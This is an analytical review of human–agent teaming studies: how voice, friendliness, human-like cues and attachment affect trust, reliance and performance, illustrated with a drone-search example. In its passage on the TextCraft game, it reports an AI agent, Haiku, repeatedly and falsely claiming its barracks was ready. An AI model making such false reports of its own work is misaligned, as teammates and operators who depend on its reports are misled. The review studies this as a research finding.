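In *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues separately varied what an agent said and how it said it. They divided 69 people into 20 teams of three or four, who met by video call and had 40 minutes to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. Each curse followed a hidden rule. The "octopus curse", for instance, applied only to chests in which no gems touched. Only three teams passed all seven milestones needed to solve the whole puzzle.

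The experimenter introduced an audio-only "Puzzle Master" as an AI assistant, and it gave teams six clues at fixed times. Half the teams heard true clues (for example, that the octopus rule concerned the separation between gems), and the other half heard false ones (for example, that it concerned the gems' sizes). Within each half, some teams heard the clues from a voice actor and others from a robotic computer voice.

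After 30 minutes, teams with true clues had passed 1.4 more milestones than teams with false clues, a statistically significant difference. By 40 minutes the gap was 1.2 and no longer significant, perhaps because several teams had realized their clues were false and caught up quickly. Teams with the human voice had passed 0.2 fewer milestones at both points, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

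The table shows how much ratings of the Puzzle Master changed when the clues were true instead of false, calculated from Westby and colleagues' regression coefficients. The trust scale runs from 6 to 30, and the others run from 5 to 25.

| Rating | With the robotic voice | With the human voice |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | +15.6 | +12.4 |
| Intelligence | +6.5 | +2.5 |
| Seeming alive | +4.0 | −2.5 |
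| Human-likeness | +3.5 | −1.4 |

True clues made the Puzzle Master seem more trustworthy and intelligent, and its voice had no significant effect on either rating. True clues also made it seem more human when it had a robotic voice, but less human when it had a human voice. Westby and colleagues suggest that people expected someone with a human voice to struggle with the puzzle as they did, and expected a machine to know the answers. This reversal needs replication, since there were only five teams in each condition, but it shows that designers can't count on a human voice to make a well-informed agent seem human.

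Westby and colleagues conclude that "function matters more than form". Their evidence that content matters is good, but their evidence that voice doesn't matter is weaker. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the human voice at 30 minutes runs from roughly −1.3 to +0.9 milestones, so the voice could have had a sizeable effect in either direction. They acknowledge that the study was too small to detect a subtle effect. The experiment also compared true clues with false ones and had no teams without clues. Some of the 1.4-milestone difference may therefore have arisen because false clues misled teams, rather than because true clues helped them.

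In an experiment by Salem and colleagues (2013), a robot gave people instructions. People whose robot made gestures that didn't match its words rated it the most human-like, but they performed worse than people whose robot made matching gestures or none.

### Showing people what the agent believes

Even accurate information doesn't always improve performance. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) used an online game in which the participant controlled a worker who had to reach one of several numbered stations. A software agent, the fetcher, had to bring the right tool there without being told which station the worker was heading for. The score depended on how many steps passed before the fetcher joined the worker.

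The fetcher worked out the goal from the worker's movements. Whenever the worker stepped away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to one. It committed to a station once its probability passed 95 per cent. With four equally likely stations, one step away from three of them raises the fourth's probability from 25 to 87 per cent, and a second raises it to 99. A worker who takes a clear path therefore already communicates the goal.

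Some participants could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and some never could. Among the 279 people in the final analysis, the three groups didn't differ significantly in steps taken (*p* = 0.97) or time (*p* = 0.93). A large benefit would probably have shown up in a sample of that size.

Amitai and colleagues suggest that the display may have overloaded people at critical moments, although the groups reported similar workloads. The information may also have been of little use. Participants already knew their own goal and could often tell from the fetcher's movements whether it had guessed correctly. If it had guessed wrongly, they could only move more clearly, which many were already trying to do. Information improves a result only if someone can use it to make a better decision. A drone that displays "assuming you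 want the north ridge searched first" would help more if the operator could correct it with a click.

The paper's subtitle says that sharing these beliefs boosts the perception of collaboration, but the evidence is tentative too. Satisfaction scores did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.11). The reported improvement comes from participants' written comments, which the researchers analysed with ChatGPT before one of them checked the analysis. In the group without the display, 36 per cent expressed confusion about the fetcher's behaviour. In the group that always saw it, 49 per cent described deliberately trying to influence the fetcher. Amitai and colleagues also cite two studies from 2023 in which agents that communicated their intentions gained people's trust without improving performance.

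Communication may still make people feel more like part of a team. In Müller and colleagues' experiment on autonomy, people felt more like a team with partially autonomous agents than with agents that had no autonomy, but high autonomy did not strengthen this feeling further. The researchers conclude from participants' comments that communication does more than additional autonomy to make people see an agent as a team member. This is plausible, but the experiment varied only autonomy, so it didn't test the effect of communication directly.

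### Friendly language models

The synthetic pilot and the Puzzle Master followed scripts, and the fetcher followed a fixed rule. Current language models can answer follow-up questions, rephrase an instruction that someone has misunderstood and volunteer relevant facts. A friendly manner can therefore help in more ways, because a person who feels at ease may ask more questions and get useful answers. Experiments with these models are also harder to interpret, because the model words every conversation differently and changing its manner can easily change the content of what it says.

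Natural conversation encourages people to see an AI as human-like. Bonny and Wynne found that people were more likely to see an AI as a human-like teammate after more exposure to simulated conversations with it. But seeing an AI as more human-like doesn't reliably increase trust, according to Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues' *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025).

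The best evidence that a chatbot's friendly manner improves performance comes from *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026). Participants had eight minutes to find an embassy among 15 buildings on a map of an unfamiliar city, starting from the railway station. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, directed them along a fixed route. It was warm and encouraging with 155 people, and brief and task-focused with 157. About 76 per cent succeeded with the friendly version and 62 per cent with the direct one, a difference of 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 24). People who used the friendly version also rated the conversation as more satisfying, by 6 points on a scale from 19 to 133.

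This is a substantial improvement, but it may not come from friendliness. The friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when people seemed confused, which is useful in any tone, and sometimes mentioned nearby landmarks. It didn't score significantly higher on whether the conversation "felt natural and human-like", so seeming more human probably doesn't explain its success. Encouragement may have kept people trying. Testing a direct chatbot that also repeated its instructions would show how much the tone mattered.

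Another 158 people clicked through written directions without a chatbot, and more of them found the embassy than with either version of the chatbot. Derner and colleagues suggest that conversation adds unnecessary work when plain instructions are enough. That probably applies to a drone's routine reports, but not when the operator needs to ask why the drone has changed its plan.

On balance, the evidence better supports the claim that informative talk helps than the claim that human-like talk helps. True clues improved results in the puzzle experiment, and the friendly chatbot's advantage may have come from its repeated instructions. A friendly manner is worth adding for performance only if it helps people use the same information better. It could do this by making them more willing to ask for help, for instance, but none of these experiments isolates such an effect.

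### When sounding human isn't enough

A language model can imitate the way people talk and still be hard to coordinate with. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested this with ten abstract figures made from geometric shapes. In each of 50 turns, one partner described a figure for the other to pick out, and then they swapped roles. Two people playing together soon settle on short names, such as "the ice skater", which work because both remember what they mean.

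In a task that involved describing figures, pairs of people improved from 81 to 93 per cent accuracy while shortening their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Two copies of GPT-5 improved from 56 to 99 per cent, but their descriptions were still 56 words long at the end. Pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 improved from 54 to only about 70 per cent. People mostly used analogies, while GPT-5 relied more on geometric detail. When describing figures to a person, GPT-5 was no more likely to reuse wording that had worked than wording that had failed.

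In a second experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use analogies and to keep its descriptions short, making them progressively shorter. With these instructions, 59 per cent of its partners thought it was a person, compared with 12 per cent under the original instructions. They also rated it as more helpful and adaptable. Accuracy improved slightly but remained well below that of two people. This small gain can't be attributed to the human-like style alone, because an analogy gives the listener different information from a list of shapes. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need similar ways of interpreting what they see. In a similar test of models that process both images and text, *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) found that accuracy did not improve over successive rounds when a person gave the descriptions and an AI followed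 them.

Jones and colleagues used GPT-5 in October 2025 with its reasoning effort set to low, so later models or more reasoning may narrow the gap. In the drone search, the drone needs to remember that "the gully" means the one the operator pointed out ten minutes earlier, which it could do while speaking in a flat voice.

Fluent messages can also slow a team down or mislead it. In *TextCraft* (2026), teams of two language models that could chat played a strategy game against teams of the same two models that could not. Chat made the strongest team worse, because the silent team could build and attack without waiting to agree on a plan. In the weakest team, a model called Haiku reported 25 times that its barracks was ready, and 21 of those reports were false. These teams had no human members, but a false report that a sector is clear could do as much damage to a search.

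An operator can't check every report, so it helps to know which ones are likely to be wrong. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, had people use an AI's help to predict incomes. People did better when they were told how well the AI performed, and explanations of its strengths and weaknesses helped them trust it more appropriately. A drone could similarly add to its report that its camera often misses people under trees. The operator would then know to check a "sector clear" report from the woods before one from the open hillside.

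## How human-like cues change trust and reliance

A drone's name or friendly voice stays the same whether its report is right or wrong, so unlike a warning about its camera, it can't help the operator decide which reports to doubt. If it changes reliance at all, it will probably make the operator more willing to accept all reports, right or wrong.

### When more reliance helps

By the earlier calculation, accepting more reports helps only if the reports are more accurate than the operator's own checks. A fuller calculation allows for people who accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right with probability *p*, and a person working alone is right with probability *h*, whether or not the AI is right. The person accepts right advice with probability *a* and wrong advice with probability *b*. When they don't accept the advice, they use their own answer.

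When the advice is right, the team succeeds if the person accepts it, or rejects it and reaches the right answer anyway. When the advice is wrong, the team succeeds only if the person rejects it and gets the answer right alone. Team accuracy is therefore:

*p*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*h*

Now suppose a friendly voice raises both *a* and *b* by *d*. The team gains *pd*(1 − *h*) from cases where the person accepts right advice but would otherwise have rejected it and answered wrongly. It loses (1 − *p*)*dh* from cases where the person accepts wrong advice but would otherwise have rejected it and answered correctly. The net change is *d*(*p* − *h*), so whether the team gains or loses again depends on whether the AI is more accurate than the person.

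The table shows this for a person who is right 70 per cent of the time alone.

| | *a* | *b* | Team accuracy, AI right 90% of the time | Team accuracy, AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cue | 0.6 | 0.4 | 83.4% | 65% |
| Cue raises all acceptance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 87.4% | 61% |
| Cue helps people spot mistakes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 90.2% | 75% |
| Perfectly calibrated reliance | 1 | 0 | 97% | 85% |

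A cue that raises *a* and lowers *b* helps at any *p* between 0 and 1, because the person gains from right advice and loses nothing on wrong advice. An AI that is right only half the time would raise this person's score from 70 to 85 per cent if they could always tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Without that ability, they would do worse with the same AI than alone.

In practice, human-like cues may raise acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice by different amounts. With the more accurate AI, acceptance of wrong advice could rise almost four times as much as acceptance of right advice before team performance fell. With the less accurate AI, performance would fall if acceptance of wrong advice rose even half as much as acceptance of right advice.

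It is unrealistic to assume that the person's accuracy doesn't depend on the AI's, since both may misread a blurred image. Dropping this assumption changes the totals in the table, but an equal rise in acceptance still changes accuracy by *d*(*p* − *h*), where *h* is the person's average accuracy. A more serious limitation is that the formula leaves out how sure people are of their own answers. Operators who defer mainly when they are unsure will gain more from extra reliance, or lose less. The formula also assumes that the cue doesn't change the person's skill or effort, and that all mistakes are equally serious, although missing the walker is much worse than checking an empty gully.

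### Liking a machine and doing better with it

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) provides the broadest evidence on physical robots, pooling 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Human-like design had a positive effect overall, but most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot. The meta-analysis found no positive effect on task performance.

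An average like that can combine gains with accurate robots and losses with inaccurate ones. The features may also have left reliance unchanged, or people may have had nothing to accept or reject in the task.

A friendly manner also may not increase reliance. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports research there suggesting that people may like a personable AI more but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. If so, *d* is negative, and a friendly manner would make a good adviser less useful while protecting people from a bad one.

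### A friendly adviser called Pixie

Researchers have to vary both a cue and accuracy to see how the cue's effect depends on accuracy. Bailey (2025) varied both in *Human or machine?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, using a game of identifying places from Google Earth images. Participants had 90 seconds to name each place's continent, country and city. An AI and a human teammate gave them suggestions, which Bailey had scripted and which usually disagreed. Participants saw the correct answer after each of the 30 images, so they could learn whom to believe.

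For half of the 44 participants, the AI introduced itself as Pixie, expressed enthusiasm about joining the team and wrote warmly. For the others, it had no name and simply stated its answer. Within each half, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time for some participants and 60 per cent for the rest. The human teammate was right only 30 per cent of the time. After each image, participants rated the AI's performance and marked which teammate had influenced them more on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI).

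| AI teammate | Influence of the AI | Rating of the AI's performance | Participants' correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, right 90% of the time | 76.8 | 87.2 | 73% |
| Pixie, right 90% of the time | 68.8 | 79.0 | 69% |
| Plain, right 60% of the time | 61.5 | 75.0 | 46% |
| Pixie, right 60% of the time | 65.2 | 77.0 | 54% |

Participants found Pixie significantly more likeable and human-like than the plain AI. They scored slightly worse with the reliable Pixie than with the reliable plain AI, but better with the unreliable Pixie than with the unreliable plain AI. This interaction between Pixie and reliability was statistically significant (*p* = 0.025), but neither difference was significant on its own (*p* = 0.77 for the reliable AI and 0.11 for the unreliable one). The thesis's table of pairwise tests appears to swap two condition labels, so these two *p*-values are matched to the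 percentages above. With eleven people in each condition, only a large difference would have been statistically significant.

Bailey's warning that human-like cues may lead people to trust an unreliable AI too much is reasonable in general, but the experiment couldn't show such harm. Most participants didn't know the places themselves, so their main alternative to the AI was a teammate who was usually wrong. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored about 90 or 60 per cent, depending on the AI's reliability, which is higher than the participants' average in every corresponding condition. Participants therefore relied too little on the AI, even when it was wrong four times in ten.

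If the influence rating stands in for reliance and *h* is 0.3, the formula roughly predicts how changes in Pixie's influence should have affected accuracy. For the reliable AI, the eight-point drop in influence should have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, close to the actual drop of four. For the unreliable AI, the rise of nearly four points in influence should have raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but accuracy rose by eight.

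Some of that difference may be chance, but Pixie's messages also differed in content. Bailey modelled Pixie's answers on how people work out a location from clues such as road signs and architecture, while the plain AI gave its answer directly. Participants could reject a wrong suggestion from Pixie if they saw that a clue didn't fit the picture. Pixie may therefore have helped people tell good advice from bad, which would improve results without much change in its overall influence. Testing a plain AI that gave the same clues would show whether Pixie's name and warmth added anything.

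### Emojis

Bailey's second experiment used emojis, a cue that is easier to add without changing the advice. Forty-three people played a similar game, again with an AI that was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. Each person saw ten answers with face emojis, ten with icon emojis such as flags, and ten with no emojis. ChatGPT had written the answers in advance, putting five to seven emojis in each answer that had any.

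Emojis made the AI more likeable and slightly raised ratings of its performance, but they didn't change trust. Bailey concludes that they didn't improve participants' accuracy either. That conclusion is a little uncertain because the thesis reports a *p*-value of 0.06 for the effect of emojis on accuracy, but the test statistic implies about 0.005, so one of these numbers must be a misprint.

Participants' trust was also poorly matched to the AI's reliability. Average trust ratings during the game were between 63 and 66 points in every combination of emojis and reliability. People trusted an AI that was wrong four times in ten about as much as one that was wrong once in ten, even though they saw the correct answer after every image. In questionnaires between rounds, they even rated the less reliable AI as more trustworthy. Bailey suggests that news about ChatGPT's errors may have made a flawed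 AI seem more familiar. Using fewer smiling emojis won't calibrate trust that hardly responds to feedback on 30 images.

### An AI that decides as people do

A designer can also make an AI more human-like by changing how it makes decisions. Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues at the University of Essex tested this in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, using a game about containing a pandemic. Players had 30 units of resources for a series of three to ten infected cities. The cities appeared one at a time, and players chose between two amounts for each without knowing how many more were coming.

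People tended to start by matching the amount of resources they sent to the severity of the outbreak. Sending more was usually better, as long as some resources were left for later cities. The "humanized" AI copied the choices of 20 people who had played earlier, so it also began by matching resources to severity and slowly improved. The other AI, a neural network, favoured larger amounts from the start. It did well when there were few cities but ran short of resources when there were many.

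In the main experiment, 20 new participants played with one or both of these AIs, without being told how they differed. Afterwards they rated their trust in each, and the median was 75 per cent for the humanized AI and 65 per cent for the other, a statistically significant difference. Yet teams made better decisions with the less trusted AI. Teams with the humanized AI did better than their human members but worse than the AI would have done alone. Nijjar and colleagues call their data preliminary and give no significance test for the difference in team performance.

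One likely reason is that the humanized AI shared its partners' habits. People who played with the neural network gradually sent more resources, which was closer to the best strategy, while those who played with the humanized AI kept matching. People may trust a partner that makes the same choices they do because it seems sensible, but it is less likely to be right when they are wrong. In a drone search, an AI that copied the operator's habits could send the drones where the operator would have looked anyway.

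The experiment doesn't show that the extra trust harmed performance. Each partner stated how confident it was, and in a team of two the more confident partner's choice became the team's decision. Participants couldn't accept or reject the AI's choice, so trust could affect the outcome only if it changed their own choices or stated confidence.

This rule works well when confidence is a good guide to accuracy, and Nijjar and colleagues gave the neural network an advantage here. They calculated its confidence partly from whether its choice was the best one, information an AI wouldn't have in a real emergency. They drew the humanized AI's confidence at random from the ratings of earlier players, whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The neural network might have lost much of its lead if it had needed to estimate its chances of being right.

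A separate experiment with 20 people compared two AIs that made identical choices, but one always stated confidence ten percentage points higher. People who played with the overconfident AI gradually became more confident, but neither their own decisions nor the team's improved.

### When trust survives mistakes

Operators also have to adjust their trust as they see more of the machine's performance. In *Almost human*, de Visser and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and gradually made the advice less reliable. Trust declined less when the adviser was more human-like, an effect the researchers call trust resilience.

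Bailey's experiment with Pixie gives this some support. At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI. Trust in the plain AI was about 1.5 points lower when it was unreliable than when it was reliable, a significant difference. For Pixie, the drop was only about 0.5 points and could easily have been chance. But different people worked with the reliable and unreliable versions, so the experiment didn't measure how anyone's trust changed as an AI got worse.

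Resilient trust is useful if a good adviser makes an occasional mistake. Suppose an operator is 90 per cent sure that a drone is working properly. Its reports are right 90 per cent of the time if it is working, and half the time if it has a lasting fault. After one wrong report, the chance that the drone is working properly falls to 64 per cent, and the chance that its next report will be right is 76 per cent. The drone is still more reliable than an operator who is right 70 per cent of the time alone. After a second wrong report in a row, the chance that the next one will be right falls to 61 per cent, which makes the operator more reliable than the drone.

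The operator is therefore right to keep relying on the drone after one mistake and to stop after two. A friendly name would help an operator who would otherwise give up on the drone too early, but harm one who already relies on it for too long. The name becomes a problem when it leads operators to base their trust on the drone's manner instead of its record, because they will then be slowest to notice a fault when noticing matters most.

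More recent work suggests that human-like behaviour can also make trust more fragile. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Sometimes Pepper gave sound advice, and sometimes it made conversational mistakes. People found an expressive version more engaging than a motionless one, but their trust in it fell faster and further when it behaved badly.

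The loss of trust also reduced reliance. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* reports that the expressive robot's mistakes reduced its influence on people's decisions. The mistakes also raised levels of the hormone oxytocin, which was linked to suspicion rather than affection in this experiment. Brain imaging showed activity in areas involved in monitoring uncertainty and inferring intentions. The researchers think people saw the expressive robot's errors as breaches of social norms and the plain robot's as technical faults.

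The two findings may be compatible because the mistakes were different. In the 2016 experiment, the advice got worse, and people may have excused a human-like adviser as they would a person having a bad day. Pepper's mistakes were in conversation, where an expressive robot had led people to expect better. Other differences, such as the presence of a physical robot, could also explain the results, and neither experiment varied both kinds of mistake.

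Trust that is easily lost isn't necessarily better calibrated than trust that persists, because an awkward reply may be a poor indicator of whether a robot's advice is sound. An operator who stops believing a drone's reports because its voice interrupts will miss good information if the camera works perfectly. The operator may also fail to become suspicious when the camera is fogged but the drone speaks smoothly.

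### Following a robot into danger

The clearest evidence that human-like form changes people's behavior comes from a virtual-reality study at the University of California, Merced. It was published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, and news outlets reported it in December 2026. About 300 students entered a detailed digital copy of a real laboratory. A guide robot led them through the building, went the wrong way twice and acknowledged its mistakes.

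Then a simulated fire or shooting began. In the fire, a device around each student's neck gave off the smell of smoke while a heater warmed the air. In the shooting, students heard screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told the students to follow it. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) reports that nearly three in five did, even though they had seen the robot get lost. They passed safe exits or hiding places on their way towards the flames or gunfire.

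The researchers varied the robot's human-likeness. The Korean journalist 홍 (2026) reports in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* that 69 per cent of the students with a humanoid robot followed it into danger, compared with 49 per cent of those with a non-humanoid one. Even with 100 students per robot, a 20-percentage-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. When the robot lost power and stopped guiding them, every student fled to safety or hid, so they apparently took the danger seriously and knew what to do.

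In the formula, *p* = 0 because the robot's advice was always wrong, and *h* = 1 because students without its guidance always chose safely. Raising reliance by 0.2 therefore lowers the share who reach safety by 20 percentage points, the worst case for a cue that increases reliance. If the robot had been directing students away from a fire they couldn't locate themselves, the same humanoid body could have led more of them to safety.

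Students who liked the robot more were also more likely to follow it into danger. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between robots, because people who are generally trusting may both like robots and follow them. The researchers suggest that extreme stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their urge to depend on others. They argue that these effects become dangerous when people see a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion.

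Virtual fires may differ from real ones, but it is hard to test people any other way. Holbrook (2023), describing an earlier stage of the project, says it is difficult to stage a convincing emergency that is safe and acceptable to an ethics board. A preregistered comparison, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, found that people behaved much the same when a robot guided them in virtual reality and in a matching physical building. One of the researchers behind a staged evacuation at Georgia Tech in 2016 told R&D World that 37 of 42 people followed a robot's instructions, while only three left by the marked emergency exit.

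Human-likeness had a smaller effect in an earlier study from the Merced group. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants decided whether images showed enemies or civilians, and a robot then agreed or disagreed. They trusted the most human-like virtual robot modestly more than the least human-like one. In another experiment, it made no difference whether a human-like robot was physically present or on a screen.

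In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a robot gave random advice, and about two-thirds of participants let it change their minds when it disagreed with them. They did so although the researchers had told them that its abilities were limited and that it could be wrong. With only two possible answers, someone who is right 70 per cent of the time alone and switches whenever random advice disagrees will be right in only 30 per cent of those disagreements. A general warning that the AI may be wrong doesn't help people identify when it is.

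Colin Holbrook, who leads the Merced laboratory, began this research partly because of military plans for drone swarms that would keep a human operator "in the loop". In *How I AI*, UC Merced's profile of the laboratory, he recommends that designers avoid making robots too human-like in some settings. The virtual-reality results support this for settings where a robot may give dangerous advice and people could manage safely without it. But almost half of the students followed even the non-humanoid robot, so an operator whose drone had no name or friendly voice would still need independent evidence, such as the camera image behind a "sector clear" report, and enough time to look at it.

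## How attachment to a machine changes decisions

In the virtual emergencies at Merced, students who liked the robot more were also more likely to follow it. Fondness for a machine can also affect decisions that have nothing to do with its advice. Suppose the operator wants to look into a narrow ravine where gusts could throw a drone against the rock. Trust concerns whether the drone will report accurately what it finds there, while attachment, an emotional bond with a particular object, concerns how much the operator would mind losing it. An operator can trust drone 4 completely and still send the rescue crew in on foot to avoid losing it.

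### How a bond forms

The best-known cases involve soldiers who use robots to deal with bombs. According to Slate's *Are Soldiers Too Emotionally Attached to Military Robots?* (2013), soldiers clearly told the researcher Julie Carpenter that a robot was a tool, yet they sometimes treated it like a person or a pet. Some saw it as an extension of themselves. The magazine Sapiens relates a Marine's story about a robot nicknamed Johnny 5, which had survived so many bombs that its team drew tattoos on it with marker pens. When a bomb finally destroyed it, each team member reportedly took home a tattooed piece.

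A name and a tattoo turn one of many identical machines into an individual, and shared danger gives the team a history with it. But Johnny 5 was also very good at its job, and other bomb-disposal teams loathed their robots, especially when the robots malfunctioned. Soldiers may simply grow fond of robots that work well.

*Emotional Attachment, Performance, and Viability in Teams Collaborating with Embodied Physical Action* (You and Robert, 2018) explains how a bond with a robot might improve performance. People can become attached to a robot because they see it as part of themselves, or because it belongs to a team they identify with. Either way, they should feel more responsible for the outcome, and so work harder, cooperate more readily and do more than the task requires. The evidence for this last step comes mostly from research on people's commitment to human teams and employers.

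The same bond also makes operators less willing to risk the machine. Let *G* be the time the search saves if a drone flies into the ravine, *L* the probability that it crashes, and *V* the delay that losing it would cause to the rest of the search. The operator should send the drone if *G* is greater than *LV*. An attached operator acts as though a crash would cause an extra delay *E*, and sends the drone only if *G* is greater than *L*(*V* + *E*).

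If flying a drone into the ravine saves 3 minutes, the chance of a crash is 20 per cent and losing the drone would delay the mission by 6 minutes, then the expected delay is 1.2 minutes and the drone should go. An operator who feels the loss as a 20-minute delay will count an expected delay of 4 minutes and keep the drone back, which wastes 1.8 minutes on average. But some operators give no weight to losing a drone. They will fly it into the ravine to save 30 seconds, and lose 0.7 minutes on average. A little attachment would improve their decisions. Attachment does harm when it makes people value a machine more than it is worth to the mission, and it makes no difference when the machine is in no danger.

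### A race with LEGO robots

A study by You and Robert put 114 people into 57 teams, each with two people and two robots built from LEGO. People drove the robots by remote control, and the robots could grip objects and say "Okay". Each team had to move five small water bottles along a cardboard course about three metres long, steering around eight plastic cones. The first person's robot carried the bottles halfway, and the second person's robot carried them to the end. Everyone received $20, and the fastest team won another $100.

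The researchers tried two ways of creating a bond and randomly assigned each team to one, both or neither. In one, participants built the head of their own robot from bricks and attached it to a ready-made body, which took about eight and a half minutes. In the other, teams chose a team name, put on basketball jerseys with the university's name, and dressed their robots in baby clothes that also carried the name. Both treatments had the intended effects, but these were modest. People who built a head saw the robot as more a part of themselves, and people in uniform identified more with their team, each by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

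After the race, participants rated their attachment to their own robot on statements such as "This robot is dear to me". The table shows each treatment's effect on attachment and finishing time, calculated from You and Robert's published correlations. The average finishing time was 259 seconds.

| Treatment | Change in attachment (five-point scale) | Change in finishing time |
|---|---|---|
| Building the robot's head | +0.5 | 0 seconds |
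| Team name and uniforms | +0.7 | 33 seconds faster |

In You and Robert's model, a team one standard deviation more attached to its robots also finished about 17 seconds sooner. They conclude that attachment improves performance and recommend that managers encourage it.

If attachment itself made teams faster, building the robot's head should have saved some time, because it increased attachment. The table shows that it saved none. This doesn't refute the paper's conclusion. At the estimated rate, the extra attachment from building a head would have saved only about 10 seconds, and with 57 teams the true effect of building could easily be 25 seconds in either direction. But the evidence for faster times comes from the uniforms.

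The uniforms could have helped even without any bond to the robots. Two strangers who have just agreed on a name and put on matching jerseys may race harder and talk to each other more, regardless of what the robots wear. You and Robert estimate that the added attachment would account for only about 15 of the 33 seconds. Controlling for which teams wore uniforms shrinks the correlation between attachment and finishing time from −0.32 to −0.21, a correlation that chance could explain in a sample of this size. You and Robert did not hypothesize a direct effect of the uniforms on speed.

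Another problem is that teams saw their time before they filled in the questionnaire, so the result may have influenced their ratings, as it did in Staw's experiment. Although they didn't know how other teams had done, they knew whether their own robot had kept dropping bottles.

The attachment was also mild. It averaged 2.8 on a scale where 3 is the midpoint, so the typical participant didn't quite agree that the robot was special. That is unsurprising after half an hour with a LEGO robot, but it is much weaker than the attachment of the soldiers who took home pieces of Johnny 5. You and Robert warn managers not to let the bond grow too strong, since people attached to one robot may do worse when they have to work with another.

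The study also measured viability, meaning whether people wanted to stay in the team. Attachment predicted viability more strongly than it predicted speed, with standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.34. As with the simulated swarms, people's feelings about a machine predicted their preferences better than their performance.

### Sparing the robot

Unlike the bottle race, the simulated missions in *Band of brothers and bolts* (Wen, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) gave people a reason to protect a robot. Earlier experiments had usually measured empathy for robots once, at the end, which can't show whether empathy changes what people do. Wen and colleagues therefore followed people's actions over time. They call their results preliminary, and conclude that empathy for a robot companion can change behaviour enough to affect whether people can complete a mission.

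A news release from the University of South Australia (2019), where Billinghurst works, gives more detail. Participants did various simulated tasks with either a personified robot or a plain one. Those with the personified robot were 12 per cent less likely to risk its destruction and paid more attention to its health. To spare it, they did more of the work themselves and took more personal risks.

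The 12 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If people put the plain robot in danger on 50 occasions out of 100, "12 per cent less likely" could mean 44 occasions or 38. The release also doesn't give the number of participants, so we can't tell how precise the estimate is.

Overall achievement was reportedly similar between participants who used their robots little or not at all and those who used them more. This doesn't show whether people with personified robots did as well as people with plain ones, which is the more important comparison. Participants also weren't assigned to hold their robots back. Skilled players may have been more willing to do so because they could manage alone, and their skill would then hide some of the harm to achievement.

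Even if personification did leave achievement unchanged, it made more work for the team. Billinghurst attributes the equal achievement to people "working harder to gain the same result", which they can do only while they have effort to spare. An operator who is already watching ten drones has little. The added burden can also be physical danger, since a rescue crew that searches the ravine on foot instead of sending the robot may find the walker just as quickly but break an ankle doing it. Personification therefore made these teams perform worse if performance includes the workload and danger that people take on, but not if it means only the mission score.

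People may also put effort into a machine when the effort would do more good elsewhere. In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy*, Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić (2024) had 220 people online observe a robot that became steadily worse at a shopping task. The robot gave a funny, sad or neutral account of itself, and the researchers repeatedly asked people whether they would help it. The sad story significantly affected their willingness to help throughout. Offering to help takes little effort in an online study, and sometimes a failing robot is worth helping. But knowing how sad its story is doesn't help an operator judge whether to keep helping it or send another robot.

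### Why the results differ

In both sets of experiments, the immediate effect of attachment may well have been to make people try harder. In the bottle race, extra effort could only go into faster driving and better teamwork, and the score rewarded both. In the simulations, people could put that effort into doing the robot's job.

They had a reason to do so only because the robot could be destroyed. A LEGO robot that hits a plastic cone can just back up, so *L* in the earlier formula is zero and the extra value people place on the robot can't change any decision. The race could therefore show a benefit of attachment but not its main drawback. Military robots are often used so that a robot, rather than a soldier, is near a bomb when it goes off. Attachment undermines that purpose, especially when the robot is meant to be highly expendable.

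Whether people bond with a robot or with the team probably matters too. Building a robot's head tied a person to that one robot and saved no time, while the uniforms tied people to a team with a shared goal, and their teams were faster. In the simulations, the personification applied to the robot itself. In later research, according to the University of Michigan School of Information, You and Robert found that workers can become more attached to a robot than to their colleagues, and that a team can then split into subgroups that behave like competitors.

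Designers who encourage loyalty to the team instead of affection for the robot may still make people attached to it. The uniforms increased attachment to the robots more than building the robots did. People who think of ten drones as teammates may be as reluctant to sacrifice one as people who are fond of a single drone called Maverick. Loyalty to the team helps with the decision about the ravine only if the operator thinks the team's purpose is to find the walker, not to bring everyone home.

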